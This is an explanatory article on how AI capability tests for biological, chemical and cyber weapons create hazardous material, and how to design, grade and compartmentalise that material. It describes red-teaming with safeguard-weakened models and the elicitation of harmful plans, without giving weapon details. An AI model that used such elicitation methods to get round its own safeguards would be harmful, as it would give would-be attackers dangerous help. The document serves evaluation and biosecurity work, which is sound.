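# Handling hazardous knowledge when experts draw out and judge dangerous AI outputs

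## Why testing an AI for dangerous knowledge produces dangerous knowledge

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Government institutes, contractors and academic specialists take part in some of these tests. An evaluator is anyone who draws out or judges a model's answers in such a test, whether an employee, contractor, outside expert or official.

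A public chatbot has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and it comes with classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) that block them and account rules that limit who can ask. Testing this version would reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got past these safeguards, because a refusal shows only that they held on that occasion. Developers therefore give evaluators reduced-safeguard access, meaning access to a model whose refusals or classifiers the developer has weakened or switched off. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that many biological evaluations take place after a model is trained but before its developer adds protections. In a process called elicitation, the evaluators then try to get the model to show the most it can do, usually through skilled prompting and extra software tools.

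If a model has dangerous knowledge, good elicitation brings it out. The knowledge is then in a chat log, in the evaluator's notes and in the memory of at least one person who understood it well enough to judge whether it would work. The stronger the model and the more careful the test, the closer the results come to the material that the developer hopes to keep from the public.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

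The standard definition of an information hazard, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside the harms of false information. A model's answer may be true, false or a mixture, so nobody knows how much of a hazard it is until somebody competent checks it.

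Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can carry risk. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a weapon blueprint, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard if a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. Pointing people to a dangerous idea or route creates an attention hazard, even without details and even when the idea is already in print. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding an effective one, and anyone who identifies the potent options shortens that search.

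Biosecurity specialists took up both ideas. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied Bostrom's definition to biology and gave historical cases in which attention did harm. In one, Japan inferred from the international repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and began its own programme. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, use the term "attention hazard" for amplifying information that is public but relatively obscure. They cite a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, who wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they were simple to produce.

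### One test from scenario to report

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an account of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. The tests included red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. This exercise can illustrate how each stage of a test creates its own hazard.

A test begins with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what skills and money they have, and what they want to make. Anthropic's panel of specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity worked on catastrophic scenarios across all stages of weapon development. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum lists these stages as ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. A set of such scenarios is hazardous before the model produces any output, because it records what well-informed people regard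 as promising ways to do mass harm. It carries an attention hazard, and also an idea hazard if a scenario is new. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise newcomers to biosecurity not to do this kind of brainstorming at all. Test designers can sometimes use a proxy task instead, which is safer and is chosen because success at it should predict success at the dangerous task.

The prompts used in testing also contain expertise. Anthropic's evaluators generally worked with an early version of the model that lacked its training to refuse, and they had web search and research tools. A group of the company's own science fellows also took part, and found that they needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that drew out anything useful. A log of successful prompts therefore shows what to ask and in what order, and a reader could probably put the same questions to another model or to a human specialist.

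The AI's output is the most obvious hazard, though also the least certain. Some of it may be accurate and specific, which would make it what Bostrom calls a data hazard. But Anthropic's reviewers also found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, yield and dose figures that were guesses, and claims that overstated what a design could do.

The expert panel then gave each scenario, which was a specific written plan, two scores. The first was for uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. It ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could supply). The second was for feasibility and ran from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a credible path that a motivated expert could follow without significant changes). The biologists' median uplift score was 2, and the experts rated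 the scenarios as largely feasible.

The last step is writing a report. Anthropic published the scores and general remarks and left out the plans. Readers still learn that the model is strong at choosing scenarios and at logistics but weak at new ideas. This information is a mild attention hazard, but it is also the evidence the public needs to check the company's conclusions. An internal record that combined the scenario, prompts, output and scores would be far more dangerous than any of them alone. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) warn in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that model output that makes it easier to create a high-consequence biological risk becomes a blueprint once it is public.

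Quite a few people can come into contact with this material. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without safeguards. The participants came through two contracting firms, and a third firm graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

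### Why the verdict can be worse to leak than the answer

Some of a raw model answer is wrong, and a thief without expertise cannot tell which parts. Anthropic observed this among its own testers, where users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while the others carried them forward. The errors in raw output thus act as an accidental safeguard, which expert review removes.

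Suppose, for illustration, that a test produces 20 plans, two of which would work. A thief who picks one at random has a 10 percent chance of getting a plan that works. If an expert approves 80 percent of the plans that would work and 10 percent of those that wouldn't, the approved pile holds on average 1.6 that would work and 1.8 that wouldn't, so a thief who picks from that pile has a 47 percent chance. The thief needs only the expert's grades for this, not the reasoning behind them. Written corrections would help the thief more, because they repair the plans that failed.

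The US government has dealt with the same effect in nuclear secrecy for decades. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) sets rules for staff with access to classified information when such information appears in public. They may keep, print and pass on an unmarked public article that contains it, but they may not do anything that would let an outsider confirm its technical accuracy. If an employee annotates the article to show that a passage is correct, the annotated copy must go to a classification reviewer and be protected as a classified document, although the printed text is unchanged. Employees may also collect public writing on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, but they must not limit the collection to publications that contain classified information, because the selection would show which publications contain it. Even "no comment" can confirm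 a statement if staff use it only when the statement is true.

In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone, as the National Security Archive (2025) recounts from declassified records. The committee overseeing them communicated with them only in writing because its members worried that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would reveal whether the designers were on the right track. The designers learned only after their final briefing at the laboratory that their weapon would have worked.

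When an expert tests an AI in a chat, the log records the expert's reactions. Anthropic noted that the model readily revised its optimistic plans when a user challenged them. An expert who objects to a faulty step may therefore get a corrected plan in the next reply, and the log then contains the error, the objection and the correction.

An expert's verdict is only an opinion about a plan on paper. Two of Anthropic's three chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0, so a thief who obtained only one of those opinions could be badly misled. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967 (2012)*, a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, says that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material, shaping the parts and surviving the assembly. A leaked grade makes an attacker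 more likely to start on a workable route but leaves most of the practical work to be done.

### How the hazard differs between biology, chemistry and cyber

Hazardous biological knowledge stays dangerous for a long time. Software makers can usually patch a flaw with some effort, but Bakerlee and Alexanian expect that fixing a specific weakness in a biological system will often be vastly harder. Lewis and colleagues point out that biological information can even become more hazardous over time if the technique it depends on becomes cheap. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, stresses that a single well-meaning scientist can release such information irretrievably.

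"Someone would have discovered it" is a weak excuse for a leak, because early release adds years of exposure. Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate this with a deliberately contrived calculation, which makes the crude assumption that risk grows in proportion to time. In their example, a new weapon design accounts for 5 percent of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years whatever anyone does. If the design becomes known today, the world faces 30 years of exposure instead of 20, and total risk rises by about 2.5 percent.

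The published evidence is thinner for chemistry, and Anthropic's panel of three is a small basis for any conclusion. States produced chemical weapons on a large scale in the twentieth century, and much of the underlying chemistry has been in the open literature for decades. A would-be user is therefore more likely to lack the judgement to choose among routes, and the experience to fix a failed step, than to lack a route. If so, the evaluator's contribution is especially sensitive in this field, because a list of documented methods adds little to the open literature, while a note on which method suits a small group, or on why a given attempt would fail, adds information the literature lacks.

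In cyber, the output can be a weapon. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and a person who copies a working one needs no laboratory, no materials and little skill to run it. Lewis and colleagues contrast a flaw in a banking program, which one individual could use, with nuclear weapons, which only large, state-like actors could build even with perfect knowledge. The expert's verdict also matters less than in biology, because anyone can check an exploit by running it against a copy of the target. An exploit becomes less valuable once the software's maker issues a patch and users install it, so the most dangerous period is between the test and the repair. A cyber evaluator can tell the maker about the flaw, a remedy that a biologist mostly lacks.

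### Why human experts still do the judging

Given the hazards of expert judgement, a developer might prefer to have software do the grading. Much testing already works this way. The Frontier Model Forum describes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, as typically automated. It says people still do most red-teaming, although automated versions are in development.

One reason is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the Nth Country report, doubted that even stolen official blueprints would convey much, because understanding is so much harder to transfer than facts. A grader who lacks this know-how, human or machine, may pass a plan that reads well but would fail in practice. But tacit knowledge also makes using experts riskier. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the hardest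 missing piece of a dangerous project is the most hazardous to reveal, that this piece may be tacit knowledge, and that its absence from scientific papers may be an important barrier to misuse. An expert who explains in writing why a protocol would fail writes some of that knowledge down, perhaps for the first time.

Novel outputs are another reason, because an automated grader can compare an answer with a key, but no key exists for a new weapon concept. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could stand in for the few specialists who could develop a novel weapon. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, mainly because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that take expertise to catch.

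Experts also have to check the automated tests. Anthropic plans to retire one test of DNA designs because it increasingly doubts that high scores indicate designs that would work biologically. Without experts who can judge whether scores match biological function, a developer could keep trusting a score that no longer reflects the danger.

Relying on people also limits confidence in the findings. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but estimates that it may rest on fewer than ten experts. The review calls for more experts and better automated tests, since slow expert grading may become impractical as models improve. Adding experts would make the conclusion more reliable but would also expose more people to the hazardous material.

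### The objection that the material is already public

Some of this caution looks excessive if models mostly repeat what anyone can find. Pannu and colleagues review two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024 that offer some evidence for this, in which people playing malicious actors planned biological attacks. Those with access to leading models from mid-2023 did not do statistically significantly better than those with ordinary search engines, and in one study the model had no safeguards. If the model added nothing to what a search engine provides, a leaked transcript would add little either.

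That evidence is now dated, and Pannu and colleagues warned against applying it to later models. As a precaution, Anthropic now treats its recent models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

The better reply to the objection is that selecting and assembling public facts can make them more dangerous. The physicists at Livermore used only public sources and had a credible weapon design after about three years. US law treated the design as secret from the moment they created it. When the Department of Energy released the report decades later, its reviewers also withheld the bibliography. Every item on it was public, but the list was sensitive because it showed which publications had mattered. The case is a limited guide to what amateurs could do, since Frank placed the three physicists in the top quartile of American PhDs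 in their field and they had the laboratory's computers for their calculations. But if people of that ability needed years to select and assemble the material, a finished selection would save a weaker group a great deal of time.

Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme shows both the danger and the limits of published research. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (RAND's Meselson Center, 2025) recounts that al-Zawahiri started the programme after studying Western biomedical publications and copied methods from leading journals. Public papers were enough to get a laboratory going, but not to achieve the large-scale release the group wanted.

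Esvelt, a biologist, answers the objection by considering how easily people can find the information. Specialists already knew that laboratories could assemble large viruses from synthetic DNA, but most people would not have realized that this applied to dangerous viruses until news coverage of one such experiment said so. He argues that each citation of a public hazard looks nearly harmless but makes the dangerous details easier for everyone to find, and he omits his own references at that point in the article. Lewis and colleagues add that sharing an easily found fact does little harm when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since they probably know it already, but does more when attackers are many and unskilled, since many of them would not find it alone.

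Secrecy also harms people, so the objection is still partly right. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new type of toxin because they believed no antitoxin existed. This also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories finally obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original finding, including the claim that existing antitoxins did not work.

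Some of the answers a test elicits are surely harmless repetition, which scores 0 on Anthropic's uplift scale, and restricting access to them would waste effort. But an expert has to read each answer to know whether it is harmless, and that review also grades the rest.

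## Deciding how much dangerous detail a test needs

Test design is the first control on dangerous material, because material that nobody elicits cannot leak. Designers decide how much a test will elicit before anyone vets evaluators or secures computers. The test itself can also be hazardous. EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a submission to the US government from a consortium of engineering biologists, warns that someone could misuse a test built to identify hazards as a guide to pursuing them.

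Designers have roughly five options, from least to most hazardous: multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to the dangerous kind, troubleshooting questions about failed experiments, proxy tasks with harmless organisms or compounds, laboratory trials with those proxies, and open-ended work by experts on the dangerous task itself. The order is approximate, since a careless set of questions can reveal more dangerous detail than a well-run laboratory trial.

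### Multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, the model returns only a letter, so the test does not have to produce any new text about weapons. The hazard is in the questions and the answer key, which experts can review line by line before anyone else sees them.

The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released publicly with *The WMDP Benchmark*. They first worked out how an AI might help attackers in biology, chemistry and cyber. They then wrote questions about precursors, neighbours or components of the knowledge an attacker would need, rather than about that knowledge itself. Published research on enhancing existing pathogens, for example, counts as a precursor to developing new ones. For the last stage of a biological attack, the release, they relied on historical cases and added nothing about pandemic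 pathogens.

Specialists flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team dropped it from the set immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those fields. Outside lawyers then helped check the set against US export controls. Li and colleagues report that the set cost over $200,000 to develop and has 4,157 questions, though the version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668.

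WMDP measures whether a model knows relevant facts. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The benchmark is therefore useful for clearing models that score low, but few models now do. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78 to 86 percent for four models that anyone can download, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

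### Troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), or VCT, covers practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the original set had 322 questions on solving problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says dozens of expert virologists supplied the questions.

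These questions reveal more than WMDP's, because each correct answer explains how to rescue a failed experiment and the answer key collects many such explanations. To limit this hazard, the developers left out explicitly hazardous material and restricted the dataset to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biology. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes the omission in the 279-question second version. Restricting the dataset also keeps the answers out of the public text that developers use to train later models. Training on the answers would inflate those models' scores.

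Meta ran the 101 VCT questions that need no images. The best of the four downloadable models scored 41 percent on them, while human experts score 22 percent. The expert score helps readers interpret a model's score, but the comparison covers only isolated problems that someone else has already described in technical language. VCT does not show whether a beginner would notice that an experiment had gone wrong, ask the right question about it, or have the manual skill to apply the answer.

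### Proxy tasks

Longer tasks can test a model's ability to plan and correct a whole procedure. If the procedure is for a dangerous agent, a good answer is hazardous, so designers substitute a harmless organism or compound that requires similar techniques. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), in advice to the US standards agency NIST, recommended such proxies when the real test would be unacceptable even in a secure environment, as with some laboratory experiments.

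Meta built two proxy tests with outside specialists. For the first, the specialists listed laboratory workflows that matter at different phases of a biological attack. They matched these to organisms with similar properties but less potential for harm, and wrote questions about the practical skills involved. For the second, they chose 15 low-risk organisms and wrote 60 full-length protocols for acquiring and growing them. Meta turned the protocols into 400 multiple-choice questions in which the model must predict a step, correct the order or spot what is missing.

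A leaked answer from such a test would do little harm. The most sensitive document is the list that matches each dangerous agent with its stand-in, because a reader could learn from it which harmless organism to practise on. Meta kept both tests private, and its report gives the scores without naming the organisms.

Cyber testers have long used practice targets with deliberate flaws as proxies. An exploit written for a practice target is mostly useless elsewhere, although the technique may carry over. Meta used 40 public challenges, ten practice machines and a private set of exploitation problems. It warns that these tests leave out much of what an attacker would face in a company, such as realistic networks, monitoring software and defenders who respond.

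A set of proxies can also cover an entire route to harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use biological tools, recommends tasks that match individual steps, so that the combined results indicate whether a model could complete the whole route. The plan that links the tasks then needs more protection than the tasks themselves.

### Laboratory trials with harmless organisms

Written tests cannot show whether a model's advice helps someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

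Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent marker. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials but no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials they needed.

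Besides using a harmless virus, the trial limited the hazard in several ways. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they carried out the steps as separate tasks without joining them into one process. They could use the models only on the study's devices during sessions. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the results and approved publication. The Frontier Model Forum, which funded the trial with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, had said in advance that this review would decide whether and when the results came out. Each funder had a representative on the board, so it was not fully independent of them.

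The main measure was whether participants completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2 percent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The language-model group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding against 55 percent, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

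The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They caution against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users might do better. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make virus production easy for beginners, but weak evidence about late-2026 models.

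### Asking for the real thing

The most hazardous option is to have experts seek the most dangerous help a model can give on a real weapon. This doesn't depend on a proxy being valid, and it can reveal routes that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But it also creates all the material that the other options avoid. The test is still incomplete, because it usually produces only a plan on paper and the evaluators are not attackers.

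Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, tried to build a repeatable test of whether AI models could help someone make or use bacterial weapons. They argue that large sets of unrelated questions can mislead. A model might fail 75 percent of the questions, yet the 25 percent it answers correctly could amount to fairly complete instructions for one important task. They also wanted the test to cover non-biological work, such as choosing a target, and attackers with little skill.

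Ten experts helped divide a bacterial attack into nine categories and 27 smaller elements, and then identified 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people without technical biology training wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers removed questions that were unclear or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside those that applied to terrorism in general. This left 1,361 questions. The researchers next planned to turn these into prompts and look for those that ordinary search tools could not easily answer.

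This last filter is almost the opposite of WMDP's. Li and colleagues chose topics whose disclosure was unlikely to add much risk, whereas Ackerman and colleagues looked for questions whose answers are hard to find. The prompts from Ackerman and colleagues should measure uplift better, but both the prompts and the answers are more sensitive as a result.

Ackerman and colleagues responded by publishing only part of the work. They judged that the ordered list of 117 tasks could serve as a blueprint, so they restricted it to vetted users. After a hazard review, they also withheld the details of the last four categories, and they offer the full outline only to people with a record of AI safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, which supported the project, said the finished set of about 1,000 prompts would also need a hazard review before release. These measures limit what readers learn, but the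 people who wrote the tasks and questions, including eight who took part because they were not specialists, had already seen sensitive material.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological design, also uses what its developers call "genuinely hazardous" tasks. They argue that tests of recall leave out the extra risk from models that can operate specialized design software. They may be right about recall tests, but a harmless design problem could also measure how well a model uses such software.

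### Whether skill transfers from the harmless case

Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP works as a proxy by testing two models on 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. Both models had about the same accuracy on these private questions as on the public ones. The researchers then used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from both models, and accuracy fell to similar levels on both sets.

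This is encouraging but limited evidence. The models were small even for 2024, and the private and public questions came from the same project and had the same format. The result suggests that a model's answers to milder questions predict its answers to more sensitive ones, but it does not show that either set predicts practical help with a weapon. EBRC warned in 2024 that existing tests did not reliably correlate with success in the laboratory.

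The method is still worth copying. A developer that doubts its proxy can check it against a small set of hazardous questions held by a few people, and give everyone else only the overall score. That set needs strict protection because it consists of the questions experts considered most dangerous.

Success at one part of a procedure seems to be weaker evidence of success at the whole. In Hong's trial, most participants who had language models learned to grow cells, but only 5 percent of that group completed the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would. People with similar expertise choose the harmless tasks used as proxies, and they may similarly misjudge whether a proxy is as hard as the dangerous task.

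A proxy's results can also fail to transfer because of how a developer trained the model. EBRC gives the example of Evo, a model that generates genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, so a proxy based on other viruses could have overstated what Evo could do with human ones. But other researchers retrained Evo on human viruses within weeks, so the proxy might have been a fair guide to what the model could do after retraining.

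A valid proxy in a laboratory trial also creates a risk, because if skill with a harmless virus carries over to a dangerous one, participants leave with some of the skill needed to handle the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by separating the steps and leaving out acquisition, which also made the trial less realistic.

Failure on a harmless proxy task is more informative than success. A real attack usually adds difficulties that the proxy leaves out, such as obtaining the agent, containing it and avoiding detection. A model that cannot help with the proxy is therefore unlikely to help with a real attack, if the evaluators tried hard to elicit its best work.

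### When high scores stop being informative

The main argument against safer tests is that capable models now do well on them whether or not they could guide an attack. A test is saturated when nearly every model of interest passes. Suppose a developer believes there is a 15 percent chance that its new model could guide an attack. If 99 percent of models with that ability and 95 percent of models without it would pass a test, a pass raises the estimate only to 15.5 percent.

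In Hong's trial, the researchers chose models partly for their strong results on VCT and similar tests, but access to the models did not significantly improve completion. They suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, which fits what Anthropic saw among its own testers. A VCT score above the expert level therefore shows knowledge of the field, but not how much the model would help an attacker.

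This objection is sound for WMDP, and increasingly so for troubleshooting questions, but the next test does not necessarily have to be more dangerous. Suppose instead that 90 percent of models with the ability and 30 percent of those without it would pass a harder test. A pass would then raise the developer's estimate from 15 to 35 percent, and a failure would lower it to 2.5 percent. Designers can often make a test harder without making it more hazardous, for example by using longer procedures, unpublished problems or real laboratory work on harmless organisms. Few people finished the core sequence in Hong's trial, so results in a similar trial would have plenty of room to improve.

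### When to use a more hazardous test

A developer should move to a more hazardous test only if the result could change a decision about releasing the model or about its safeguards. This fits EBRC's advice to first define the capabilities that would present a significant risk, and then design tests around those thresholds. EBRC adds that a very specific definition of a dangerous capability can itself be an information hazard, so the thresholds may also need protection.

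To apply the rule, the developer writes down the possible results beforehand, with the decision that would follow from each. If every result leads to the same decision, the test is unnecessary. If the decisions differ, the developer checks whether a safer test could show which one is right. If none could, the developer compares the benefit of the hazardous test with its danger. In principle, the test is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than *L*, where *p* is the chance that the result changes the decision, *B* is the harm that the change would prevent, and *L* is the expected harm from leaks that the test makes possible. Nobody can measure *B* or *L* precisely, but if *p* is zero, the test isn't worthwhile whatever their values.

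Meta's report on its Code World Model shows how a safer test can be enough. Meta wanted to know whether releasing the model would add to the danger from models already available. The model scored at or below the strongest comparison model on every biology and chemistry test, so a more hazardous test would probably not have changed the decision under that standard. Critics could object that the standard allows whatever risk the earlier models carry. Meta also did not test what a user could achieve by retraining the model for harm, which anyone who downloads it can try.

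A developer that intends to release its model whatever the tests show could use the rule to avoid testing altogether. The decisions that count under the rule should therefore include those of regulators and other outsiders who could delay or restrict a release, and the developer should commit to its thresholds before it sees any results. Helping governments prepare defences can also justify a hazardous test, if somebody can name the defensive measure that depends on the result.

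### A worked example

Heron is a fictional model that its developer plans to offer to the public with classifiers on. It scores 90 percent on multiple-choice questions and makes almost no mistakes on the proxy protocols. On troubleshooting questions, it scores 50 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts. The testing team proposes that six experts spend two weeks eliciting complete plans for real biological weapons.

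One aim of the exercise is to learn whether Heron could help a beginner make a known agent. The developer already assumes that it could, and has built the classifiers for that reason. It would keep them whether or not the experts obtained useful plans, because six people failing over two weeks would not show that every attacker would fail. The developer therefore cancels this part of the exercise, which avoids creating the plans.

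The team also wants to know whether the classifiers work, which does affect the release. It can find out by counting refusals, without asking experts whether the answers are correct. The team could base its test on *BioTIER* (2026), which has 398 prompts that a public system should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Software can record whether Heron answered each prompt and then delete the text. The developer delays the release if Heron answers more than 1 in 20 of the prompts it should refuse. One real developer uses the same limit for restricted biology and chemistry questions.

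The last aim is to learn whether Heron could replace the few specialists able to design a new kind of weapon. The developer has committed to offering Heron only to vetted customers if it could, and to releasing it generally if the estimated chance that it could is below 5 percent. The current estimate is 15 percent, and the saturated tests cannot change it much. The team therefore writes difficult design problems about harmless organisms, using unpublished results as the answers, and expects these to distinguish between models as well as the harder test described above does. If Heron fails them, the estimate drops to 2.5 percent and the team stops testing.

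Heron passes, and the estimate rises to 35 percent. A hazardous test could now change the decision in either direction, so the developer approves a smaller version of the original exercise. The experts examine only the stage of design that remains in doubt, use a few scenarios, do not assemble a complete plan, and stop as soon as they can tell which side of the threshold Heron falls on. If the developer would restrict Heron to vetted customers at 35 percent anyway, it can do so without running even this smaller exercise.

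## Sorting the material by danger and dividing it among evaluators

Even a small hazardous test, such as the one Heron's developer approved, produces prompts, model outputs and expert judgements. It may also rely on reference answers, which experts write beforehand for judges to compare the outputs with. These items differ widely in danger, so the developer can grade each one by the harm its release would do, and divide the more dangerous items so that nobody sees more than their work requires. If the developer locks up every item equally, evaluators lose time over harmless pages and will probably start taking shortcuts with the rest.

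### Grading prompts, outputs, answers and judgements

Four grades of danger are probably enough for most tests. The scheme below is an example based on the hazards described so far, and a developer could reasonably divide the grades differently.

| Grade | Effect of a release | Typical material | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing to a textbook or simple web search | Refusals, general science | Everyone on the project |
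| 1 | Shows which topics worry the testers, or gives slight help | Single prompts, proxy tasks, overall scores | All evaluators in that domain |
| 2 | Saves a capable attacker time on one stage | Single reference answers, unchecked outputs about real weapons, sequences of successful prompts | Evaluators working on that stage |
| 3 | Helps someone through several stages, repairs a failed attempt or reveals a new route | Confirmed plans, written corrections, complete answer keys | Two or three named people |

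The grader places an item by asking how much it adds to what a likely attacker could easily find, how much of the route to harm it covers, whether anyone competent has confirmed it, and how long it will stay useful. A working exploit might start at Grade 3 and drop to Grade 1 once most users have installed the patch.

Judgements are the easiest items to grade too low. If a model writes a plan with a fatal flaw, a reviewer's verdict of "fails" adds little and could be Grade 1, but an explanation of which step fails and how to fix it is Grade 3, even though the plan itself was worthless. A verdict of "works" raises the plan's grade only for someone who has both, so the plan can stay at Grade 2 if the developer stores verdicts apart from outputs.

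Reference answers should get a higher danger grade than a model's answers to the same questions, because an expert has already confirmed them. The accuracy of unread outputs is unknown, so the safest rule is to give each one the grade of the most dangerous plausible answer to its prompt and let the first qualified reader lower it.

A collection can also need a higher danger grade than any single item in it, as with the ordered task list that Ackerman and colleagues restricted. Graders should therefore assess each collection as a whole as well as the items in it.

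### The Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed a more formal grading scheme for biology in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. It has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for data about pathogens. A dataset's level depends on how much training on it would help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. Each level from BDL-2 upwards keeps the controls of the level below and adds its own.

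| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells) | Managed access | Audit logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits, a record of each user's purpose |
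| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks, alerts shared between institutions |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use | Secure research environments, decoy records, checks on typing and cursor patterns |
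| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance | Provenance records, facial recognition |

More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in principle at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Some early experiments also support these controls. Besides the work on Evo, Bloomfield and colleagues cite ESM3, a protein model that did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data.

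The levels are provisional. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous data are functional, meaning measurements of what a virus does rather than its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. If such predictions work widely, they would have to revise the scheme, because the upper levels would protect the wrong data.

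The scheme fits test transcripts poorly. A page of plain advice on rescuing a failed experiment may teach a novice a great deal while teaching a new AI model almost nothing. Since BDL-0 includes every type of data that the other levels do not name, most transcripts would fall there and carry no restrictions. So would all material on bacteria, toxins, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, because the upper levels cover only viruses.

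Some outputs of AI agents could qualify for a higher level. BDL-1 includes software-predicted viral protein structures, so a structure that an agent generates during a test might count. The examples for BDL-4 include sequences of variants shown to be more dangerous. A model's untested suggestion would probably not meet that description even if an expert called it plausible, though the expert's opinion would make a leak more hazardous.

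Bloomfield and colleagues also want objective rules that leave little room for local judgement, based on details such as the viral family and the quantity of data. These rules can't fully sort test material, because its danger depends on whether it is correct. They could still set the provisional grade before anyone reads an output.

The proposed controls carry over to AI tests better than the levels do. In a trusted research environment, approved users bring their analysis to the protected data, and a checker decides what may leave. For an AI test, the checker could hold back protocols and release scores or vetted summaries. Bloomfield and colleagues also call for a neutral body to enforce the rules, with deadlines and a route for appeals. AI developers also need outside graders, because a company that grades the danger of its own test records could use a high grade to hide embarrassing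 results.

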